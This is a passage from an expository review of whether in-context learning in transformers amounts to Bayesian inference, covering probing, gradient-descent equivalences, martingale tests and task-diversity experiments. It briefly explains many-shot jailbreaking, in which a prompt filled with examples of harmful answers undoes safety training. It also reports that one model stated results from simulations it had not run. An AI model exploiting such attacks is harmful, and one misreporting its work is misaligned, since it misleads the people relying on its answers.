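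In a process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional activations reproduced this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned beliefs to inputs before fitting the projection, so the fitting method alone had not created it. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for how such networks update beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, while attention handles many positions at once. They find that attention heads carry out a partial, parallel version of the Bayesian update.

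These results are evidence that the networks represent a posterior over the current state of a single familiar process, but not that they represent one over tasks. The linear map also shows only that the information is present in a network. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers have to alter it and see how the predictions change.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested for a posterior over tasks by intervening on activations. Each task was a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving between ten visible states. In two-layer transformers that had memorized their training chains, the second attention layer averaged information about neighboring states into a single vector. Replacing this vector in a sequence from chain A with one from a sequence from chain B made the network predict according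 to chain B. A linear decoding analysis also indicated that the vector represents the posterior over chains and not just the counts of neighboring pairs. This is good evidence for an internal posterior that affects predictions, but only in that setting, because networks trained on many more chains used a different circuit. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) similarly reports that interventions on activations changed later predictions in the way Bayes' rule requires.

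In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the belief-state method to six pretrained language models. They gave the models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models and recovered the correct beliefs from the activations with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting a different belief into the activations generally moved the next-token forecast towards the one that belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. But high R² values alone can mislead, because for most of the processes, activations from sequences with only short-range structure also scored surprisingly high. And since a belief determines the next-token forecast, the inserted belief may have worked only through the information it contains about the next token.

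### The same predictions from gradient descent

In a rival description of in-context learning, the network runs a learning algorithm during its forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction. The usual candidate is gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error. The adjustments apply to a temporary estimate in the network's activations, such as the coefficients of a linear function, while the network's weights stay frozen.

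The idea goes back to work on linear regression in 2022 by Akyürek and colleagues and by von Oswald and colleagues. As Panwar and colleagues summarize it, they showed that transformers with one attention layer learn to perform one step of gradient descent. The reason is visible in the algebra. Starting from coefficients of zero, one step of size η on half the summed squared error gives this prediction for a new input x:

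prediction = η × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The prediction is a weighted sum of the earlier outputs yᵢ, and each weight measures how well an earlier input xᵢ matches the new one. A simplified attention layer, without the usual normalization of its weights, can compute this sum.

Gradient descent and Bayes' rule can nevertheless agree on every prediction. Ridge regression fits a coefficient w by minimizing

Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)² + λw²

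where the penalty λ discourages large coefficients. Now suppose a Bayesian learner has a Gaussian prior for w with mean 0 and variance τ², and the outputs contain Gaussian noise with variance σ². The negative logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)² / 2σ² + w² / 2τ²

Multiplying this by 2σ² gives the ridge formula with λ = σ²/τ². The ridge solution is therefore the peak of the posterior, which is also its mean because the posterior is Gaussian.

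For example, let the prior variance be 1 and the noise variance 0.25, and let the prompt contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3). Ridge regression with λ = 0.25 gives w = 8/5.25, or 1.524. The Bayesian calculation adds the precisions (inverse variances) from the prior, 1, and the examples, 5/0.25 = 20, so the posterior mean is (8/0.25)/21, again 1.524. Starting from 0, gradient descent on half the ridge loss with step size 0.1 reaches 0.8, 1.18 and 1.36 in its first three steps, and is within 0.001 of the same answer after ten. For a new input of 3, all three methods predict about 4.57. With matching settings they also agree on any other data, so testing point predictions cannot distinguish them.

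Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a broader equivalence in *Context-Adaptive Inference*. With squared loss, linear prediction and fixed features, explicitly adapting parameters to a context and implicitly routing information through a network are both a form of ridge regression.

The overlap extends to discrete hypotheses. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies a task in which hidden weights determine how strongly each past token influences the next. It shows that a three-layer transformer can compute one exact step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent. A common form of this algorithm multiplies each probability by exp(−step size × gradient), then rescales the results to add up to one. If each hypothesis's gradient is its log loss on the data and the step size is 1, the multiplier is the likelihood, so the step is Bayes' rule.

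Dherin and colleagues (2025) describe the effect of context as an implicit change of weights. In a simplified transformer block, suppose that attention produces the vector a for a token without the context and a′ with it, and that the next layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W. Then

W a′ = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The context has the same effect as adding ΔW to the frozen weights. This identity holds for any a′ and any nonzero a, even in an untrained network. It is another way to describe the computation and is not evidence against the Bayesian account.

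### Evidence that could separate the two descriptions

Gradient descent that stops early makes different predictions from a Bayesian with a fixed prior. In the example, one step of size 0.1 without a penalty gives 0.8, the same answer a Bayesian would give with a prior variance of 0.05 instead of 1. If more examples raised the sum of squared inputs from 5 to 8, the matching prior variance would be 0.125. No single Gaussian prior fits both cases, so researchers could detect early stopping by varying the number of examples.

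In the experiment with first weights of 3 and −3, the Bayesian prediction averages two regressions in proportions that depend on the data. The transformer reproduced this average, which gradient descent on one ridge loss with a fixed penalty can't do. A more elaborate algorithm could still reproduce it, and Panwar and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may be a practical way for a network to approximate Bayesian inference.

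Another test is whether a transformer's uncertainty matches the posterior's. In the ridge example, the posterior implies a variance of about 0.68 for the output at x = 3, while ridge regression gives only the prediction, 4.57. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer to output a full distribution in a regression task with three coefficients, and its distribution came within 0.034 nats of the Bayesian one. The network must therefore have computed more than a point estimate, although it could have done so without representing a posterior over the coefficients.

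The most direct way to test how a network makes its predictions is to edit its activations. If it runs gradient descent, successive layers should contain successive estimates, and if a researcher changes one, later layers should continue from the new value. If it represents a posterior, editing the encoded probabilities or precisions should change its predictions by the amount Bayes' rule gives. A network could pass both tests, because gradient descent is one way to calculate a posterior mean.

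## Do large language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Without a known prior, researchers can't check a large language model against the correct posterior. They can instead test for a property that every Bayesian learner of a certain kind must have, or choose tasks so simple that the prior soon stops mattering. Most of the models they have tested fail by a strict standard. How far they fall short depends on the task, the model and how researchers measure the model's probabilities.

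### A test that needs no prior

Data are exchangeable if their probability does not depend on their order. For the learner with the fair coin and the 90% coin, the sequence heads, heads, tails has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.5 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.103, and so do the other two orders. Data are exchangeable for any Bayesian who assumes independent draws from a fixed but unknown source. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse, that any predictor that treats an endless sequence as exchangeable predicts exactly like a Bayesian who has some prior over sources and assumes independent draws from one of them.

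Exchangeability also implies the martingale property, which Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) turned into a test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. The property requires that, given the data so far, the next observation and every later one have the same distribution. For two coin tosses, this follows because exchangeability gives heads-tails and tails-heads the same probability. The first toss is heads in heads-heads and heads-tails, and the second is heads in heads-heads and tails-heads, so both tosses have the same chance of heads.

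To forecast a later toss, a learner can imagine the tosses in between and average the forecasts that would follow, weighted by their probability. After three heads, the learner with two coins predicts heads on the fourth toss with probability 0.841. Its forecast of heads on the fifth toss would be 0.865 if the fourth were heads and 0.715 if it were tails. The weighted average, 0.841 × 0.865 + 0.159 × 0.715, is 0.841, the same as the forecast for the fourth toss.

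Suppose a learner also starts at 0.841 but overreacts, moving to 0.95 after a head and 0.70 after a tail. Its next forecast averages 0.910 when weighted by its own probabilities for the flip, so it has become more confident without seeing any new data. No prior over coins could produce these numbers, because any such prior gives heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads the same probability, and here the probabilities are 0.042 and 0.111.

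A violation therefore rules out Bayesian inference over independent draws, whatever the prior, but not Bayesian inference in general. A Bayesian who suspects that someone may swap the coin halfway through has good reason to care about order, and the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues do not produce exchangeable tokens either. Falck and colleagues conclude that a model which fails the test follows no reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning. This conclusion is too strong, because a language model's next-token probabilities always multiply to give one distribution over sequences, and each prediction is a conditional probability under that distribution. A failed test means that this distribution is not a mixture of independent draws.

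### The 2024 experiments

Falck and colleagues motivate the test with a clinical trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50 before deciding whether to stop the trial early. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model's expected result should be the same for patient 51 as for patient 100. If it drifts, the company's decision depends on how many patients the model generates.

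The researchers ran three experiments on synthetic data. The first used binary outcomes with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a one. The second used numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third used short texts about patients, in which 70% of patients with a symptom had a disease, compared with 30% of those without it. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. Each model continued the data many times, and the researchers compared statistics of these continuations with those of a reference Bayesian model.

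Given 50 binary outcomes, the models produced continuations of 25 outcomes that mostly stayed within the reference model's 95% range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Continuations of 100 outcomes left the range more often. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated from the Bayesian reference in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on the patient texts.

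The failures on short continuations of normal data and patient texts are stronger evidence against Bayesian updating than the drift on long continuations, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going off course at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues expected such errors from any approximate learner, so they removed outliers and relied mainly on short continuations.

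Falck and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty shrinks at the right rate. The spread of a Bayesian's estimate of a coin's bias falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the data halves it. They estimated each model's spread from how much the share of ones varied between its continuations. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on binary data. This is plausible because the argument that training leads to Bayesian prediction applies only to pretraining.

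Sampled continuations give a noisy estimate of a model's forecasts. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reduces this noise by tracking the model's full predictive distribution at each step as the model conditions on its own output.

### Do positional encodings explain the violations?

A transformer receives a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the text. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that this signal makes predictions depend on the order of the examples. They kept the weights and tokens of Qwen2.5-7B fixed and restarted the position count for each example. The variance of its predictions across orders fell about 21-fold, while its log loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. The same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 in a control task where the model needed order information because the first example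 had a special meaning.

They also trained small transformers from scratch. Without a positional encoding, the order of the inputs made no difference beyond rounding error. That result is weak evidence because it was guaranteed by the design of these networks, which pooled their inputs in a way that ignores order.

The explanation also covers only part of what Falck and colleagues found. Chlon and colleagues reordered data that a prompt already contained, whereas the martingale test concerns data that a model generates. Even if the overreacting learner's forecasts depended only on the numbers of heads and tails, and so did not change when earlier tosses were reordered, they would still drift from 0.841 to 0.910. Removing positional information therefore would not necessarily stop a language model's forecasts from drifting.

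Chlon and colleagues accept that exact Bayesian inference over exchangeable data is ruled out, but argue mainly that the violations add little log loss relative to a Bayesian reference. This extra loss is again a KL divergence. After 256 binary observations, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures were calculated after mixing 1% of uniform guessing into the models' predictions.

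After 256 observations, though, almost any sensible method gives the same forecast. Small samples are more informative, because a forecaster who copies the observed frequencies assigns zero probability to any symbol that has not appeared. After four observations of four-symbol data, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies, by 0.76 bits. But Chlon and colleagues first averaged the model's forecasts over many orderings of the same data, whereas a user who enters one prompt gets the forecast for only one ordering.

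The benefit of averaging over several orders instead of using a single one varies widely. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B by only 0.0023. When the prompt contained a set of evidence passages, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### A poor prior or a poor update

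A model's forecast can be wrong because of its prior or because of how it weighs the evidence. A poor prior matters less as data accumulate. Suppose a learner starts as if it had seen seven heads and three tails, and therefore predicts heads with probability 0.7. After 100 tosses with 20 heads, its forecast is 27/110, or 0.245, which is close to the observed frequency of 0.2. But a learner that weighs evidence wrongly may stay wrong however many tosses it sees.

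Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that the main problem is the prior. Before seeing any tosses, all the models they tested gave heads a probability above one half. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped models without instruction tuning, which generally still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Showing the models actual tosses helped much more. Three tosses improved the forecasts considerably, although even 100 did not make the forecasts fully accurate.

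Their own measurements also show a problem with updating. They gave models 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 tosses of one that lands heads 25% of the time. They then fitted a rule that multiplies the earlier counts of heads and tails by a discount factor before adding each new toss. A factor of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. With a lower factor d, the newest toss's share of the evidence behind the forecast approaches 1 − d as tosses accumulate.

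| Model | Discount factor, base model | Discount factor, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the newest toss contributes 53% of the evidence, compared with about 1% after 100 tosses for a Bayesian who assumes a single coin. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless describe the discount on older tosses as slight. Discounting them makes sense for a learner who thinks the coin might change, as it did in this experiment, so we can't tell from the fitted factors whether the models update badly or just allow for a change of coin.

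In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, tosses of coins with fixed biases, one per conversational turn for 100 turns. Smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger models' forecasts often moved too far towards 0 or 1. A prior that allows for moderate biases can't explain such extreme forecasts after so many tosses. The prompt's wording might explain them, because it asked the model to "predict the next flip", and the best single guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A model trained to give good answers may put most of its probability on that guess.

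Another of their tasks separates two steps of Bayesian prediction. The model first had to use up to 50 of a user's film ratings to infer which of four types the user belonged to, and then predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions did not reliably improve. Some gap between the models' predictions and the Bayesian reference was to be expected, since the reference used each type's full distribution of ratings while the models had only the averages.

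### Learning curves with a Bayesian shape

Other researchers fit a formula to the way a model's predictions change as the number of examples grows. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive theirs from Bayes' rule:

p(next example) = Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn+1) / Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn)

Here n is the number of examples so far, ρₘ is the prior of task m, and Pₘ is the probability that task m gives to each example. K measures how much evidence one example provides. With K = 1, n = 3 and the two coins as tasks, the formula gives a probability of 0.841 for another head.

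Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small transformers they trained on GINC, the synthetic language of Xie and colleagues. The fitted priors were roughly uniform, like the true ones. When they fitted the formula to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, its normalized error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law, the best of three non-Bayesian formulas.

The advantage did not carry over to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, where the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163 and the others ranged from 0.160 to 0.168. Arora and colleagues therefore say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove it. The free parameter K weakens the test further. It allows for examples that contain several tokens, but would also hide a consistent tendency to give evidence too much or too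 little weight.

The formula can still separate a model's prior for a task from what the model has learned about it. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. In their fits, tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior, but enough examples of it in the prompt still raised the posterior probability to nearly 1. This would explain why many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of harmful answers, can undo safety training.

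Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, Bayes' rule is addition. If every example favors a concept equally strongly and independently, each one adds the same amount, so the log-odds should rise in a straight line. Bigelow and colleagues use a curve that flattens out:

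log-odds after N examples = b + c × N^(1−α)

The constant b represents the prior, c the strength of the evidence, and α how quickly the value of further examples declines. If b = −6 and c = 1, the concept reaches a probability of 0.5 after 6 examples when α = 0 and after 36 when α = 0.5. With α = 0.5, the probability is 0.12 after 16 examples and 0.88 after 64, so the change looks sudden even though the log-odds rise smoothly.

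Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to push its answers towards a concept. In their formula, steering adds a constant to the log-odds, so it works like a change of prior. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities across five personas. Because those strengths were left out, the predictions test whether the effects of steering and examples are additive. Bigelow and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

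Bigelow and colleagues included the flattening, which does not come from Bayes' rule, because earlier studies had found that predictions improve as a power law of the amount of context. The flattening may mean that models give later examples too little weight. But if a model treats similar answers from one persona as overlapping evidence, discounting the later ones is consistent with Bayes' rule.

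### Stated and next-token probabilities

All these experiments on coins and personas used next-token probabilities. Researchers can also ask a model to write down a probability, such as "70%". This number can differ from the model's next-token probabilities because it is text that the model predicts. If people often write inconsistent probabilities, a perfect Bayesian predictor of human writing would reproduce their inconsistencies. Inconsistent written probabilities are therefore poor evidence against the theory that next-token prediction is Bayesian.

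*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o using stated confidence, token probabilities and how often a model repeated an answer. On science questions, supporting evidence raised GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.94, as it should. Irrelevant passages lowered it to 0.71, although they should have left it unchanged. Explanations that reached the right answer by luck slightly raised confidence as measured by token probabilities or repetition, but not stated confidence. These results are not a clean test of updating, because the study measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer could change with the evidence.

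A martingale test of stated beliefs can avoid that problem by keeping the claim fixed. A Bayesian must expect new evidence to leave the probability of a claim unchanged on average, even if the data are not exchangeable. *Martingale Score* (2025) therefore checks whether a model's prior belief predicts which way that belief will change. This consistency check does not establish whether the stated beliefs are sincere. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which compares stated beliefs with decisions, points out that a decision-maker could truthfully report beliefs that break the rules of probability.

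Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss for anyone who accepts a model's probabilities as fair prices. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, a bettor who accepts those prices would pay $1.10 for two contracts that together return $1. When a model gave each probability in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When a model gave all the probabilities in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

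Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two settings. In Twenty Questions, the model's beliefs about a hidden animal had to agree with its own judgments of how likely each answer was. In ProteinWorld, the model had to classify an invented protein from experimental results, using a prior and likelihoods given in the prompt. Without reasoning, all five models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, departed substantially from Bayes' rule in both settings. By the end, the models' probability for the correct answer was on average more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's.

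Most of the gap closed when the newer models could reason before answering. Their posteriors were then almost exact in the simpler version of ProteinWorld. In a harder version, whose posterior has no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

A model that passes ProteinWorld this way has calculated with a prior and likelihoods that the prompt supplied. This ability is useful, but the Bayesian account of in-context learning describes a different one, implicitly updating a prior learned in pretraining.

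### Training a model to update

Developers can also train a model to update better. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma-2 9B on a five-round task. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. One version had been fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the user's true choices.

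The first version agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was near the chance level of 33%. Neither fine-tuned version did significantly worse when the researchers shuffled the earlier rounds. When the first version disagreed with the ideal assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, so its mistakes partly followed the Bayesian ranking.

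The first version's activations also contained a more accurate belief about the user's preferences. Transferring these beliefs into the second version improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the first. The second version therefore had less accurate beliefs and also used them less well. These results show that fine-tuning can teach a transformer to update well on one task, and imply that pretraining had not taught Gemma-2 to do so, at least on this task.

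### What "approximately Bayesian" can still mean

"Nearly Bayesian" most precisely means having a small extra log loss compared with a stated Bayesian reference. On binary data, an extra 0.02 bits per prediction is small by most standards, but over 100 predictions it adds up to 2 bits, which means the model gives the whole sequence a quarter of the probability that the reference gives it. A model can therefore be nearly Bayesian for one forecast and still drift from the reference when it generates a long series of data.

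The Bayesian model used for comparison needs to be fixed in advance. If we could choose its hypotheses freely, we could explain forgetting by sources that change, flattening learning curves by examples that overlap, and extreme forecasts by a prior that leaves out coins with moderate probabilities of heads. Each explanation may be right, but we can test it only if it also predicts how the language model should respond to other data. We can also infer little from good updating on coin flips about how a language model would respond to evidence for a richer family of rules.

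Most of the evidence comes from older or smaller models. The tests of next-token probabilities mainly cover GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 2 and 3, Mistral 7B, Gemma 1 and 2, and Qwen 2.5. The newest models in these studies are Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the evidence on them is mainly about stated probabilities. None of the studies tested the strongest proprietary models of late 2026. Gupta and colleagues note that their method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which developers of closed models often do not provide.

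## Why do models trained on enough tasks solve tasks they never saw?

A Bayesian learner whose prior covers only its training tasks can't learn any other task, however many examples it sees. Small transformers trained on a few tasks behave like this learner. But with enough training tasks, they solve new tasks of the same kind almost as well as possible, even though they could lower their training loss by favoring the tasks they have seen. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with linear regression, where exact formulas give the best possible predictions for both training tasks and new ones.

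### Two ideal estimators

In their experiments, a task is a list w of eight numbers, and each prompt contains up to 16 examples of one task. In each example, the input x is a list of eight random numbers. The output y is w · x (the matching numbers multiplied together, then added up) plus random noise with variance σ² = 0.25.

Before training, the researchers draw M tasks from a standard normal distribution, where M is the task diversity. Every training sequence uses one of these M tasks, chosen at random, with new inputs and new noise. After training, they test the network on new examples of the same M tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution.

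For the M training tasks, the lowest expected error belongs to an estimator called dMMSE, short for discrete minimum mean squared error. It averages the training tasks w₁, …, w_M by their posterior probabilities:

ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp[ −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ² ]

The inner sum runs over the examples so far, and the probabilities pᵢ add up to one. For tasks drawn from the whole normal distribution, the best estimator is ridge regression:

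ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs, y is the vector of outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is σ² because each entry of w has prior variance 1.

The two estimators can differ greatly even in one dimension. Suppose the training slopes are +1 and −1, the true slope is 0.2, and every example is x = 1, y = 0.2. The squared error is 0.64 for the slope +1 and 1.44 for −1. With σ² = 0.25, their likelihoods after one example are proportional to exp(−1.28), or 0.278, and exp(−2.88), or 0.056. dMMSE then gives +1 a posterior probability of 0.83 and estimates a slope of 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66. The ridge estimate after n examples is 0.2n/(n + 0.25), or 0.16 after one.

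| Examples | Posterior of slope +1 | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.178 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.195 |

Each example multiplies the odds of +1 against −1 by about five, because +1 is closer to the true slope. More data therefore moves dMMSE's estimate further from the true slope. But the narrow prior helps on a task from pretraining. If the true slope is +1 and the first example is x = 1, y = 1, dMMSE estimates 0.999 after that example, while ridge estimates 0.8.

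### The task-diversity threshold

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, its errors closely matched those of dMMSE, so it did very well on training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it gradually came to resemble ridge regression.

Part of this shift is unsurprising, because as M grows, the training tasks fill the space more densely and dMMSE itself approaches ridge. But the transformer came close to ridge with far fewer tasks. At 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, the transformer was about as good as ridge on new tasks, while dMMSE was still clearly worse.

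Raventós and colleagues located the change more precisely by keeping the tasks fixed and training on more sequences. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, more sequences brought the network closer to dMMSE, as one might expect, since dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss. From 2¹⁵ tasks, more sequences made the network more like ridge, on training tasks as well as new ones. They call the point between these values the task-diversity threshold. It was the same whether the extra sequences came from larger batches or more training steps. For a four-layer network, the threshold was about 2^11.5, or 2,900 tasks, and training for four times as long did not move it.

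The threshold also depends on the network and its training. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Adding layers or widening the vectors raised it in the small network, plausibly because a small network with more capacity can store more tasks. Widening the vectors of the standard network had no effect. The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 2¹⁴ for 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ for 32. This increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space densely, which is exponential in the dimension.

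These values vary between setups. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the same numbers of dimensions and examples but a two-layer network and less noise. Their networks ended up close to dMMSE with 128 tasks or fewer and close to ridge with 362 or more. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a transition also occurs when the training tasks are not spread evenly in all directions, and that its position does not depend on the test tasks.

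Above about 64 tasks, the standard network of Raventós and colleagues had a higher loss on its training tasks than dMMSE would have had. The argument that next-token training rewards Bayesian prediction over the training tasks still holds, since dMMSE has the lowest expected loss. The networks didn't reach that minimum, and they predicted better on new tasks as a result.

### Is this learning "non-Bayesian"?

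In the title of the paper by Raventós and colleagues, "non-Bayesian" means only that the network is non-Bayesian with respect to the distribution of pretraining tasks. Ridge regression, as we saw, matches Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior over all possible tasks.

In these experiments, the prior in the training data gives each of the M training tasks a probability of 1/M and every other task zero. A model's effective prior is the one whose Bayesian predictions match the model's own. The two priors are the same when M is small, but once M passes the threshold, the effective prior is much wider than the one in the data.

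Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network matched ridge regression only because transformers use that algorithm whatever the tasks, which they could do without representing any prior. They drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so ridge is no longer optimal. Above the threshold, the network matched the optimal estimator for the Laplace distribution instead. It had evidently learned something about the shape of the distribution behind its training tasks.

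Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This is reasonable as long as researchers specify the assumptions before they look at the behavior, because a prior chosen afterwards could fit many kinds of error. The regression results meet this condition because the wider prior is the distribution from which the researchers drew the tasks, rather than one they fitted to the network's answers.

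### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the transition by treating training itself as a kind of Bayesian inference. They consider two candidate predictors. The memorizing predictor has a prior over the training tasks only, like dMMSE, and the generalizing predictor has a prior over the whole distribution behind them, like ridge. They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two, where the weights depend on how far training has progressed:

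log-odds of memorizing = γ × N^(1−α) × loss advantage − complexity penalty

N is the number of training steps. The loss advantage is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on training tasks. The complexity penalty reflects how much more information it takes to specify the memorizing predictor, which must include the whole task list. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate this information by comparing the compressed file sizes of each predictor's code and data. They fit three numbers to the network's behavior: α and γ, which control how fast evidence accumulates, and an exponent that adjusts the complexity penalty.

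For example, suppose α is 0.5, γ times the loss advantage is 0.1, and the penalty is 20. After 10,000 steps the log-odds are −10, so the network generalizes almost completely. The log-odds reach 0 after 40,000 steps, where the two predictors have equal weight, and +10 after 90,000, where the network memorizes. A longer task list increases the penalty and usually reduces the loss advantage. If the penalty doubles and the advantage halves, the crossover moves from 40,000 steps to 640,000. A network trained for 500,000 steps would then still generalize.

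This formula explains two observations. At a fixed training length, training on more tasks leads to generalization. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network generalizes first and memorizes later, a pattern that Carroll and colleagues call "transient ridge" in the regression setting. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar effect of task diversity in a simplified model, where the loss on test tasks rose during training with a task diversity of 10 and fell steadily with 100.

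The formula predicts behavior well. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on regression, classification, and predicting balls drawn from an urn. They fitted the three numbers separately for each of 72 experimental settings, each with 11 training runs. In regression, the predictions explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs, including under conditions they had not used for fitting. Networks with wider layers memorized more easily, and their fitted complexity penalty was smaller.

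Wurgaft and colleagues' account has some limits. They modeled behavior only on sequences from the training tasks. In three of the classification settings, they had to multiply the estimated size of the generalizing predictor by five because their measure of complexity did not capture how strongly the networks tended to memorize a few items. They also assume that training favors simple predictors, and they include the generalizing predictor among the candidates from the start. The formula therefore explains when a network uses the wider prior better than it explains how the network acquired that prior.

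Carroll and colleagues provide some independent evidence about complexity using the local learning coefficient, which measures how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. A lower value means more nearby weight settings work equally well, so the solution is simpler in this sense. For networks that ended up near dMMSE, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks. It passed the value for ridge at about the point where networks began to resemble ridge on their way to dMMSE. But it stopped rising at around 32 tasks, which they had not expected. They suggest that these networks may have only partly approximated dMMSE.

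### Does more training undo generalization?

Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above the threshold, further training only makes a network behave more like ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor during training, but moved faster towards the memorizing predictor.

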